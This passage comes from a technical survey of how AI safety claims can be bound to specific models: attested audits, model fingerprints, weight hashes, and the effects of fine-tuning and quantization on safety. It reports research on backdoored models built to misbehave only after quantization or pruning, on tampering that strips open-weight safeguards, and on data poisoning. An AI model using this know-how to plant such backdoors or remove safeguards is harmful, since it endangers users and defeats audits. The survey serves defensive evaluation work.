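The enclaves in the prototype had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues added an optional step before the audit. An enclave receives the model M, quantizes it to produce M_q, hashes both and signs a statement that ties the two hashes together. This statement attests one step in the lineage of M_q, so other people can accept M_q as a quantized version of M without seeing the weights of either.

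The developer may then offer users M but have M_q audited. Schnabl and colleagues describe the link between the two models as a way to convince others that the audit of M_q is a valid approximation. But the hardware establishes only that the stated code turned M into M_q, and the audit result need not hold for M. For example, if the toy model f(x) = wx + b has w = 0.69 and b = 0.29, its highest output is 0.98, so it fails the limit of 0.95. Rounding both weights down to one decimal gives 0.6 and 0.2, with a highest output of 0.80, so the rounded model passes. An attested audit of the rounded model would be correct, but users of the original would still get outputs above the limit.

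The prototype's results show that this is hard to settle with a benchmark. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, and a version quantized to 4 bits. The quantized version scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, against 58.9% for the original, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. On 500 prompts meant to test for toxic language, the quantized model gave 12 toxic answers and the original 13. These counts are too small to show that the two models are equally safe, and the toxic answers could have come from different prompts.

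### What the audit costs and whom it requires people to trust

The prototype ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave therefore cost about 2.2 times as much as the plain processor and 48 times as much as the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues give 21.7 as their overhead relative to a graphics chip, but that figure matches the overhead of the plain processor, not the enclave. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip.

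Most of the overhead came from the lack of a graphics chip, and Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with one to reduce it to as little as five times. Duddu and He report that the major cloud companies now offer trusted execution environments with graphics chips, which makes it practical to run large models inside them.

Everyone involved has to trust the maker of the hardware, since every signed statement depends on the maker's key. In the prototype, the maker is Amazon, which also runs the cloud. If Amazon used the same setup to certify a model of its own, users would have to trust Amazon's claims about its own model. Repeating the audit on hardware from several makers would let each user choose which maker to trust. But it would put the weights and test questions at greater risk, because a single broken enclave could leak them.

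Researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. Partly for this reason, the signed measurements cover the enclave's firmware and program, so users can reject versions with known weaknesses. Users also have to trust the auditor's judgment, because the test stays secret and they see only its hash and result.

### Names that lead to different systems

Most users of hosted models have no attestation and rely on a name, such as "gpt-4o". Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examine what such a name refers to. They call the name an identifier and define a configuration as everything that could affect the behavior under test, including weights, prompts, filters, tools, software and hardware. A resolution r maps each identifier to a configuration, or to ⊥ if there is none.

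A resolution r is stable for an identifier i over a context C if r maps i to the same configuration throughout C. The context might be a period of time, a region or a group of users. A claim about the system called i is *bound* for use in C if r is stable for i over C and r(i) is not ⊥, and *unbound* otherwise.

Git, a program that tracks versions of files, has identifiers of both kinds. It identifies each saved version (a commit) by a hash, which always refers to the same files. A branch, such as "main", moves to each new version added to it. So "commit 3f9a… passes the test" is a bound claim, while "main passes the test" becomes unbound with the next change.

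A claim that isn't tied to a specific system may still be true of the one somebody tested, but later readers can't tell which one that was. If they repeat the test and get a different result, they can't tell whether the original claim was wrong, their method differed or the system had changed.

This happened with GPT-4o in April 2025, when ChatGPT users noticed that the model had become unusually agreeable. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, OpenAI blamed a training update that had given too much weight to short-term user approval, and reversed the change within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout. Researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

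Some OpenAI responses contain a finer identifier than the model name, a field called system_fingerprint, which OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration that handled the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values, 11,600 for each of six model names, between March 11 and May 10, 2026. Four of the names include a date and are supposed to refer to a fixed version. The researchers used the same account, prompt, random seed and settings each time, so any variation should have come from OpenAI's side.

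| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Number of different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The field does not identify a fixed model, because then each dated name would have had only one fingerprint. But the study does not show that OpenAI changed any weights, since the fingerprint may also depend on hardware and serving software, OpenAI does not document exactly what it means, and the researchers did not compare the answers. The fingerprints do contain some information about the model. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 version and none with the other two dated versions of GPT-4o, as we would expect if it pointed to the August version. But a user who sees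 a new fingerprint can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model or sent the request to a different server. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated, and its newer interface does not include it.

Ristea and Mavroudis consider two better ways to bind claims about hosted models. One is attestation, which needs the provider's cooperation. The other is to send the model a fixed set of questions at intervals and compare the answers. This works without the provider's help but gives only a probability that the model is the same. The comparison would also have to allow for ordinary variation between servers. A provider that knows the questions could adjust a new model to answer them as the old one did, so the researchers suggest keeping some questions secret and changing them over time.

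### Why a hash of the weights is both too fine and too coarse

Even if a provider attests to the hash of its weights, the hash won't correspond exactly to the property people care about.

It is too fine because different files can compute the same function. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(1 − x)

The order of the hidden units doesn't affect the function. If we list the second unit first, we get 5·ReLU(1 − x) + 2·ReLU(x), and at x = 0.25 both versions output 4.25. (In larger networks, rounding can make the outputs differ slightly.) But the numbers in the file are now in a different order, so its hash is different. A layer with 100 hidden units has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, nearly all of which give a different file. Saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash.

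We could try to fix this by sorting the hidden units in some standard way before hashing. That handles reordering but not other changes that preserve the function, such as scaling, where 2·ReLU(x) is replaced with 1·ReLU(2x). For large networks, deciding whether two arbitrary sets of weights compute the same function is a difficult verification problem.

A guarantee can therefore still hold when the hashes don't match. If someone can show that the new file is only a reordering of the old one, a proof about the old file that assumes exact arithmetic also holds for the new one. This is an easy case of claim (d), with U as the set of all reorderings.

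A hash of the weights leaves out much of what determines a system's behavior. An OMS signature can also cover the tokenizer and configuration, but a provider's filters, tools, serving code and instructions to the model usually stay on its servers and can change at any time.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards. The claim "This system blocks requests for help with a cyberattack" could therefore be true of Fable and false of Mythos, and a user could not determine from a hash of the shared weights which of the two they had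 reached.

The safeguards can also affect harmless work. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* a 5.1-point gap between the previous versions of Fable and Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

In some cases, two sets of weights have answered queries sent to a single model name. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A proof about Fable's weights would not have covered those answers. This can matter for safety, because paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. A result for Mythos may therefore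 not hold for Fable, even though Fable's safeguards are meant to add protection. If a safeguard works by switching models, testers have to examine the second model too.

The remedy is to hash and attest everything that the claim depends on. For a proof about a network in exact arithmetic, the weights and architecture are enough. A claim about what a service will refuse also depends on the filters, the instructions and the rules for switching between models. But including more makes the binding more fragile, because every change to a filter then produces a new system that nobody has tested. A provider that updates its filters daily could bind such a claim for only a day at a time.

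### What binding cannot supply

People can sign false statements. A developer could sign the toy model with w = 0.7 and b = 0.3, falsely state in a second signed document that its output never exceeds 0.95, and every signature check would succeed. An attested audit is better evidence, because the hardware attestation ties the result to a particular test run on a particular model. People still have to judge whether the test measures what they care about.

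An auditor could use the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues to run a sound verifier inside the enclave instead of a benchmark. The signed result would then establish P(θ₀) for weights the public never sees, at least for anyone who trusts the hardware and the verifier. If the weights are public and the verifier produces a certificate, users can check the certificate themselves without trusting a signer. They need the hash only to confirm they are checking the right file.

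A hash also can't show which data or earlier models went into training, because it depends only on the contents of the weights file. A developer can sign a statement about the training, but readers must again trust that the developer is telling the truth. The attested quantization step provides stronger evidence because the enclave ran the step itself. Attesting months of training on thousands of chips in the same way is much harder.

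Fine-tuning a model or rounding its weights produces a new file that the old signature doesn't match, even if the model's behavior hasn't changed. CoSAI asks whoever modifies a model to sign the new version, and it describes chains of signatures that link each model to the ones it came from. If a model turns out to be biased, auditors can follow the chain back to the data or the step responsible. The chain is evidence of which models a model came from, but whether a property of an earlier model still holds depends on what each step did to the weights.

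## Does a verified property survive changes to the weights?

The toy model with two weights lost its guarantee after one training step, and also after rounding. Large language models have no such proof, so researchers test how safely a model behaves before and after a change. Most people who modify a model want to adapt it to a task or make it cheaper to run, and don't intend to weaken its safeguards.

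### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fraser and colleagues, whose scores varied so much between random seeds, fine-tuned their models on two public collections of everyday questions and answers, using versions without any safety-related questions. Every fine-tuned model fulfilled a substantially larger share of unsafe requests than its original did. Training for longer on the same data either raised that share further or left it at its new level.

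To find out why, they had one model write its own answers to the same questions and then fine-tuned it on those. Under the same training procedure, the model became much less harmful than one trained on the human-written answers. With one of the two collections, it became slightly safer at first. So the damage seems to come mainly from new content or a new style in the data. A guarantee that limited only the learning rate and number of steps would not account for the effect of the data.

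Testing a model only once before and once after fine-tuning can also mislead. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times, its score varied, generally more so after fine-tuning.

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models from the Qwen, GLM and Llama families on four tasks, such as sorting news by topic. The average share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 32.21% before fine-tuning to 39.91% after. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rate rose from 28.6% to 53.3% when it learned to label sentences as positive or negative, but for GLM-4-9B it fell from 23.1% to 20.2% when it learned to sort news. A developer therefore can't predict a fine-tuned model's safety by assuming a standard drop from the original's.

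Wang and colleagues also propose a repair that uses a small set of additional weights, extracted once for each kind of model. They adjust the strength of these weights with a few examples, then add them to every fine-tuned version. This lowered the average success rate by 11.48 percentage points, to below where it had started. But each repaired model has a new set of weights, so it needs its own test.

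### How rounding affects safety

Quantization, which rounds a finished model's weights to lower precision, can make the model more or less safe. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes the evidence on quantization's effects on safety as inconclusive. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can weaken a model's tendency to refuse requests or unintentionally strengthen it. According to earlier research discussed in *Jagged Robustness* (2026), the effect also differs between areas of safety.

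A quantized model's accuracy also doesn't show whether it is still safe. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested several models on medical questions. When quantized to 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on one exam better than any other model, but it had the largest loss of safety, as its refusal rate on harmful medical requests dropped by 17.8%. In four of five models, two methods of repairing the quantized weights restored accuracy on one exam but lowered it further on another.

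### Knowledge that returns after rounding

Quantization can even restore knowledge that a developer has removed. Unlearning methods train a finished model to lose particular knowledge, such as facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) showed that rounding the weights after unlearning can bring back much of the removed knowledge. In one example, the rounded model retained about 89% of what it was supposed to have forgotten.

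This happens because rounding can erase the small changes that unlearning makes to the weights. For example, a weight that unlearning moves from 0.66 to 0.68 rounds to 0.7 both before and after. If this happens to most of the weights, the rounded unlearned model is nearly identical to the rounded original.

*QUAIL* (2026) describes this more generally. Rounding sorts weights into buckets of width Δ and gives every weight in a bucket the same value. A change smaller than Δ/2 will often leave a weight in its old bucket. If the weights are spread evenly within their buckets, a change of size δ < Δ moves a fraction δ/Δ of them to a new bucket. For example, a change of 0.02 moves one weight in five if the buckets are 0.1 wide.

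In real models, the fraction can be far smaller. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that existing unlearning methods changed weights by amounts 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest bucket of a common 4-bit format. By the formula above, at most about 2% of weights would move to a new bucket.

One study tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about hazardous biology. When a method had clearly lowered the model's score, rounding the weights reversed part of the reduction. This rebound was up to 5 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, but 6 to 7 according to its introduction. Other methods kept their effect after rounding, but they had lowered scores by an average of only 1.6 points in a series of 94 experiments.

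Sadhu and colleagues propose a method that changes only the part of the network that seems to hold the unwanted knowledge. It then enlarges any change smaller than the narrowest bucket to that bucket's width. With this method, rounding reduced the model's score on the hazardous questions by a further 4 points.

They say their changes are guaranteed by construction to survive rounding, which would be a claim of form (d) with U containing one kind of rounding. However, they set out to prove only that the rounded weights differ from those of the rounded original, and different weights can still hold the same knowledge. The buckets in this format also have unequal widths, so a weight in a wide bucket could move by the width of the narrowest one and still round to the same number. The evidence that the knowledge stays hidden after rounding therefore comes from the test result rather than the proof.

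In tests of *KUDA* (2026), most of the forgetting also survives rounding to 8 or 4 bits, although the 4-bit models lose some usefulness. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a substantial gain in robustness from perturbing only about 0.1% of the weights. So rounding doesn't inevitably undo unlearning, but a developer who plans to release a 4-bit model has to test that version.

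### Models that misbehave only after a change

The changes described so far did harm by accident, but a supplier can also deliberately design a model to misbehave after someone else makes a routine change to it. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this for pruning and describes earlier work that did the same for quantization and fine-tuning. The released model passes its safety checks, and the user later unknowingly triggers the bad behavior.

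Several kinds of weight change can trigger misbehavior in a single model. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) tested all 156 combinations of four language models, three kinds of misbehavior and 13 methods of quantization, pruning or merging. In 137 of them, the changed model showed the intended misbehavior at least 20% of the time. Some compression methods the researchers had not targeted also triggered the misbehavior.

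In such a case, the rounded model could misbehave even if the hash, the signature and even an attested quantization step were all correct. Experience with other models doesn't help much either, because most of it comes from suppliers who weren't trying to deceive anyone.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that people should evaluate models in the form they will deploy. An auditor who expects users to run a 4-bit version should test that version and publish its hash. Alternatively, a proof could cover every set of weights in a region that includes all the rounded versions users might make. No supplier could then hide a violation of the proved property in one of those versions.

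### When the holder wants to remove the safeguard

Anyone with a copy of the weights can change them in any way. If U in claim (d) contains every possible change, the holder can turn θ₀ into any other set of weights of the same shape. The claim then becomes "P(θ) for every θ", which doesn't depend on θ₀.

Such a claim can be true only if the architecture alone ensures P. For example, the toy model has a built-in cap, and a classifier with ten outputs can never choose an eleventh label. Even these properties last only as long as the holder keeps the architecture, and someone who runs the model on their own computer can delete the cap.

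An architecture cannot guarantee that a model refuses harmful requests, because the same architecture can also hold weights that never refuse. A useful guarantee of refusal must therefore limit the weight changes it covers. When someone wants to remove the safeguard, the natural limit is the amount of effort removal takes. In their survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make removal sufficiently onerous.

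Defenders also can't make removing a safeguard require more resources than training a new model from scratch, because an attacker can always discard the old weights and do that instead.

### Recovery time

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, measure the cost in training steps. We first choose a dataset that represents the unwanted behavior and a threshold ε for the loss, which measures how far the model still is from that behavior. We also specify an attack A, including which weights it trains, which training algorithm it uses and how it sets the step size. The recovery time is

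τ(θ; A) = the smallest number of steps after which the expected loss is at most ε

If the attack never succeeds, the recovery time is infinite. The recovery time for a set of attacks is that of the fastest one. A certificate of tamper resistance is a number B such that B ≤ τ(θ; A) for every attack A in the set.

By this definition, a successful attack is more informative than a failed one. If somebody removes a safeguard in 50 steps, the recovery time is at most 50 for every set of attacks that includes theirs. If an attack fails after 10,000 steps, we learn only that this attack needs more than 10,000 steps, and another might need ten. Testing can therefore show that a safeguard is weak, but a certificate that it is strong has to cover attacks that nobody has tried.

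### Slowing down fine-tuning

Suppose a model has one trainable weight, a, and a fixed scale, s, and outputs s·a for every input. The developer releases it with a = 0, so it outputs 0 whatever s is. An attacker wants it to output 1.

If the attacker uses gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size η (eta), each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηs². With η = 0.1:

- If s = 1, each step leaves 90% of the error, and removing 99% of it takes 44 steps.
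- If s = 3, each step leaves 10%, and two steps are enough.
- If s = 10, each step multiplies the error by −9, so the output swings back and forth ever more wildly and training fails.

All three models compute the same function before the attack, but the attack affects them very differently. In the third case, the attacker could reduce the step size to 0.01 and succeed in one step. This is harder in a real network, because one step size usually has to work for many directions in weight space. In the toy model, s² is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends. If one direction has curvature 1,000,000 and another has curvature 1, a step size of one millionth is safe for the first but removes only a millionth of the remaining error in the second at each step. Removing 99% of that error would take about 4.6 million steps.

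A defense from February 2026 uses this idea. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on a network's largest curvature. The bound depends on how much the network's weight matrices can stretch a vector. The paper's method, SpecDef, increases this stretch in a few layers and adds other layers that compensate for it. The model's outputs stay practically the same, while the curvature can become as large as the developer wants. According to standard theory, an attacker then needs smaller training steps and more of them.

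One experiment applied SpecDef to a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. With the stretch multiplied by 10,000, training broke down at all five learning rates tested. General test scores hardly changed, even with much larger multipliers. In a second experiment, which trained the model to answer harmful requests, some runs still succeeded at 10,000, and SpecDef needed a multiplier of a million to stop them all.

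The same researchers' tests of ten earlier safeguards show that a recovery time means little unless we know which attack was used. They counted the steps each model needed to reach 60% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. At the highest learning rate, all ten safeguards failed within 20 to 126 steps on average. One safeguard, TAR, looked strong at the lowest learning rate, where the model scored only 31% after 510 steps, but it failed after 66 steps at the highest rate.

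Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on their approach. An attacker who understands the defense can reduce the defended model's largest stretch from M to the k-th root of M by making the model up to k times as large. If M is 1,000,000, doubling the model's size reduces the stretch to 1,000, and tripling it reduces the stretch to 100. If the defender squares M, the attacker only has to double k to get the same result. Under standard assumptions about the network, this limit applies to every defense that works by raising the curvature without limit.

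SpecDef can stop a user from accidentally weakening the safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning, but it can't stop a skilled attacker with enough computing power. It also slows down all fine-tuning, including harmless fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons to download an open model.

### Keeping knowledge out from the start

Another approach is to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The stronger of two filters removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training, those containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

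The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the models still substantially resisted learning it. By the researchers' comparison, they withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles did not improve their knowledge of biological threats. Fine-tuning on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's processing of harmful material.

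These results have two limits. First, the 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics chips, so resisting it does not mean an attacker can't recover the knowledge. Second, the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and did well when each question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

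### Same function, different recovery time

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues questioned whether missing knowledge is the reason the filtered models resist fine-tuning. Two models can compute the same function but relearn at different speeds, as with s = 1 and s = 3 in the toy model. Real networks can also be rescaled this way. For example, 2·ReLU(x) can be rewritten as 1·ReLU(2x).

They took the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* and rescaled some of the weights in a way that, in exact arithmetic, leaves all outputs unchanged. They then trained each version for 293 steps on questions from WMDP-Bio and tested it on those questions and on held-out ones. The table shows averages over three runs, except for the last column, which shows medians.

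| Version | Score on training questions | Score on held-out questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up with the unfiltered one on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model recover more slowly than the released version of the filtered model, although the unfiltered model had lost no knowledge. So a difference in recovery time between two models need not reflect a difference in the knowledge they contain.

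In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues go further and call the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* simply an artifact of how the weights represent the model. The experiment doesn't fully support this. On the held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model still scored 6 points lower than the unfiltered one. The attack was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps O'Brien and colleagues used, and it relied on a simple training algorithm. Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues restrict the conclusion to these runs and this training budget.

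They found a larger effect in a very small language model that had unlearned a task. Rescaling the model, again without changing its outputs, cut the recovery time from 280 steps to 25, but this result comes from a single pair of runs.

Their theoretical argument is stronger. If a certificate depends only on a model's outputs, it gives the same number B to all weight vectors that compute the same function, so B can't be higher than the shortest recovery time among them.

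That time can be as short as one step. Suppose a model outputs a·x, where x is either 1 or −1, and an attacker wants it to output x. If a = 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the right answer. But the model's structure makes the task easy to learn, so one step of gradient descent with step size 1 changes a to 1 and makes every answer correct.

A small change to this example gives the opposite result. If the model outputs a·b·x, it outputs 0 both at a = 0, b = 1 and at a = 0, b = 0. Gradient descent again solves the task in one step from the first point, but it never moves from the second, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, which is zero. The same function therefore has a recovery time of one step or infinity, depending on the weights. The recovery time is infinite only for an attacker who starts exactly at a = 0, b = 0, since moving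 b slightly away from zero would let training proceed.

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that filtering and unlearning may still slow attackers down. But a certificate would also need an argument about how quickly any permitted attack can make progress from the released weights, and removing information doesn't provide one by itself.

### What defenders can still claim

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of safeguards against tampering. It compared 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defenses, under nine kinds of tampering, including two kinds of harmless fine-tuning. For each model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful. The harmfulness score ran from 0 to 1 and depended on whether the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were.

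The researchers counted a tampered model only if it lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a damaged model can accept every request without being able to help. When they dropped this condition, one attack on Qwen3-8B reduced its score from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective attack was usually fine-tuning that teaches the model to respond to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning also made models more harmful, though by less. The best defended model used TAR, and its highest harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But its knowledge score was only about 0.18 before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

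Most of these models had at most eight billion weights. In smaller experiments, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with. The study covers only safeguards that train a model to refuse, so its results don't apply to filtered models like those in *Deep Ignorance*.

Defenders can still claim that a model resists a stated attack with a stated budget. Hossain and colleagues tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Qwen3-8B reached a harmfulness of 0.56 without a defense and 0.07 with Booster, a defense whose settings they had tuned against this attack. This protects against a user whose data happen to contain a few harmful examples. But under the full-strength attack, every combination of model and defense in this experiment reached at least 0.82.

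Casper and colleagues report that developers often describe their defenses as withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples or steps. When other researchers have tested such defenses, the best has withstood only several hundred steps. A developer's claim is more credible if outsiders chose the attacks, and more useful if it lists the learning rates and training algorithms they tried.

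Even a correct count of fine-tuning steps doesn't show how much money or effort an attack takes. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Attackers also need suitable training data, but according to the survey, it is unclear whether getting it would hold them back.

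## What can be guaranteed about a training procedure?

A guarantee about a training procedure would also apply when a developer retrains a model from scratch. This is claim (b), that procedure A produces a model with property P with probability at least 1 − δ. A procedure that discards every model that fails a sound check of P satisfies this claim automatically, but most properties people want have no such check. Without one, the options are to run the procedure many times and examine the results, or to analyze how it works.

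### How much testing can show

We can state the limits of testing in terms of Luo and Barber's two kinds of risk. Let f̂ be the model that algorithm A produces from n training examples, and let the loss measure the model's error on one example. The model risk R(f̂) is the average loss of f̂ on new examples, and the algorithm risk Rₙ(A) is the average of R(f̂) over training sets and seeds.

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, model risk and algorithm risk are error rates. Model risk is easy to measure, because a thousand new examples are enough to estimate an error rate to within about three percentage points. To measure algorithm risk, we need many models, each trained on new data.

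Luo and Barber ask how well a *black-box test* can do this. Such a test can run the algorithm as often as it likes, on real, resampled or invented data, but it can't use the algorithm's code. It should declare that the algorithm risk is below some threshold τ (tau), and the chance of a false declaration must be at most α (alpha), whatever the algorithm and the data. The test's power is the probability that it makes the declaration when it is true. With N examples available and a loss that has an upper limit, they prove that

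power ≤ α × (1 + (τ − R)/(R_max − τ))^(N/n)

where R is the true algorithm risk and R_max is the highest risk that any model could have. (The exact theorem uses a slightly larger number in place of τ, but the difference vanishes as N grows.)

Suppose there are two equally common labels and we want to show only that the algorithm does better than guessing, so τ = 0.5. A perfect algorithm has R = 0, and a model that is always wrong has a risk of 1, so the number in the outer brackets is 2. With only one training set's worth of data, N/n is about 1, and a test with α = 5% detects even a perfect algorithm only about 10% of the time.

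A contrived algorithm shows where this limit comes from. It produces a perfect model unless its training set contains an example of a certain rare kind, in which case the model is always wrong. Suppose half of all training sets contain such an example, so that the algorithm risk is 0.5. Half the time, the tester's own data contain none, and the algorithm looks exactly like a perfect one. So if a test approves a perfect algorithm with probability q, it approves this one with probability at least q/2. The test may approve this one with probability at most 5%, so q is at most 10%. Inventing examples doesn't help, because the tester would have to guess the rare kind among infinitely many possibilities. Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants a few harmful examples in the training data, can make real training go wrong in a similar way.

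In this example, more data quickly raises the limit on power. With k training sets' worth, the limit is 5% × 2ᵏ, so five sets are enough to detect a perfect algorithm every time. A simple test achieves this by splitting the data into batches, training one model on each, trying each model on one further example and counting the errors. Luo and Barber show that when n and N are large and R_max is close to 1, reusing the data in other ways cannot do much better.

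Stricter claims need far more runs. Suppose we want to show that less than 1% of a procedure's runs produce a model without P, and that we can check each model for P. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no failures in k independent runs would be at most 0.99ᵏ. This drops below 5% at k = 299, so that many runs without a failure would support the claim with 95% confidence. If we allow one failure, we need 473 runs. A procedure with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets the claim, but it would get through 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time.

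Luo and Barber prove that if the loss has no upper limit, the power of a black-box test never exceeds α, however much data it uses, so the test does no better than approving algorithms at random. A failure too rare to appear in any of the runs could still be bad enough to dominate the average. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to bound a procedure's expected harm by testing. Similar limits apply to comparisons, such as "method A is better than method B".

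### When stability helps

We might avoid these limits by assuming that the algorithm is stable, meaning that no single training example matters much. Luo and Barber measure stability by β, the average change in the loss on a new example when we remove one training example. For an algorithm without randomness, they show that R(f̂) differs from Rₙ(A) by at most 2nβ on average.

With n = 1,000 and β = 0.00001, for example, the average difference is at most 0.02. Nearly every training set then gives a model with about the same risk, so we can test one model and apply the result to the algorithm. But if we know only that β is at most 2/n, which is 0.002 here, the original limit on power applies in full. This is because the contrived algorithm also meets that condition, even though half of its models are perfect and the other half are always wrong. Its β is only about 0.00035 at n = 1,000, since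 removing a single example usually changes nothing.

So stability helps only when it is strong enough to make the two risks nearly equal. Luo and Barber point to an earlier result that black-box tests of stability face a similar limit, so testers can't easily establish stability from the outside either.

### New data and new seeds

These theorems limit what we can learn from a fixed amount of data, but a developer can still rerun the procedure on the *same* data with new seeds. After 299 clean runs on one dataset D, the developer can conclude, again with 95% confidence, that training on D fails for fewer than 1% of seeds. This is weaker than claim (b), because it doesn't cover training on next year's data. But it may be the only version of the claim that testing can support for a company that already trains on most of the text it can get, because that company can't assemble 299 separate training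 sets.

The obstacle is then the amount of computing required. Chang, Kuo and colleagues report in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) that an earlier team spent about 15,000 hours of chip time on each training run of a model with seven billion weights. Doing 299 such runs would take about 4.5 million hours of chip time, or six months on 1,000 chips, for a model that is small by current standards. Fine-tuning takes much less computing, so repeating it hundreds of times is more realistic.

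### How much models differ between runs

Few developers come close to 299 runs, but several recent studies have trained the same language model a handful of times. Average scores on standard tests tend to be stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, changing only the seed. Accuracy was similar across most runs of the same size, but the models often disagreed on individual questions. Their agreement was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

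Two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both were among the ten largest models. A developer who had trained only three of those ten would have had a 47% chance of missing both.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found a similar pattern in models with three billion weights. Across three seeds, the average score ranged only from 54.0 to 54.5, but scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6 points. The apparent effect of a new training method on that test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so with a single run, the researchers could have concluded that the method helped or that it hurt, depending on the seed.

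Larger models may vary less between random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-word predictions differed between models trained with different seeds. The predictions diverged partway through training, then slowly converged again in larger models but never in smaller ones.

The most informative study on safety is by Chang and colleagues, who took models with a billion weights from three training runs on each of 25 datasets and gave every model the same safety training, with two seeds each. They then measured how often each of the 150 models refused each of about 3,200 harmful prompts. The per-prompt refusal rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same original run, 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models from runs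 on different data. Which prompts a model refuses therefore depends much more on the particular run than on the dataset. A model's overall refusal rate depends more on the data, which accounted for 49% of the variation between models, compared with 32% for the original run and 19% for the seed of the safety training.

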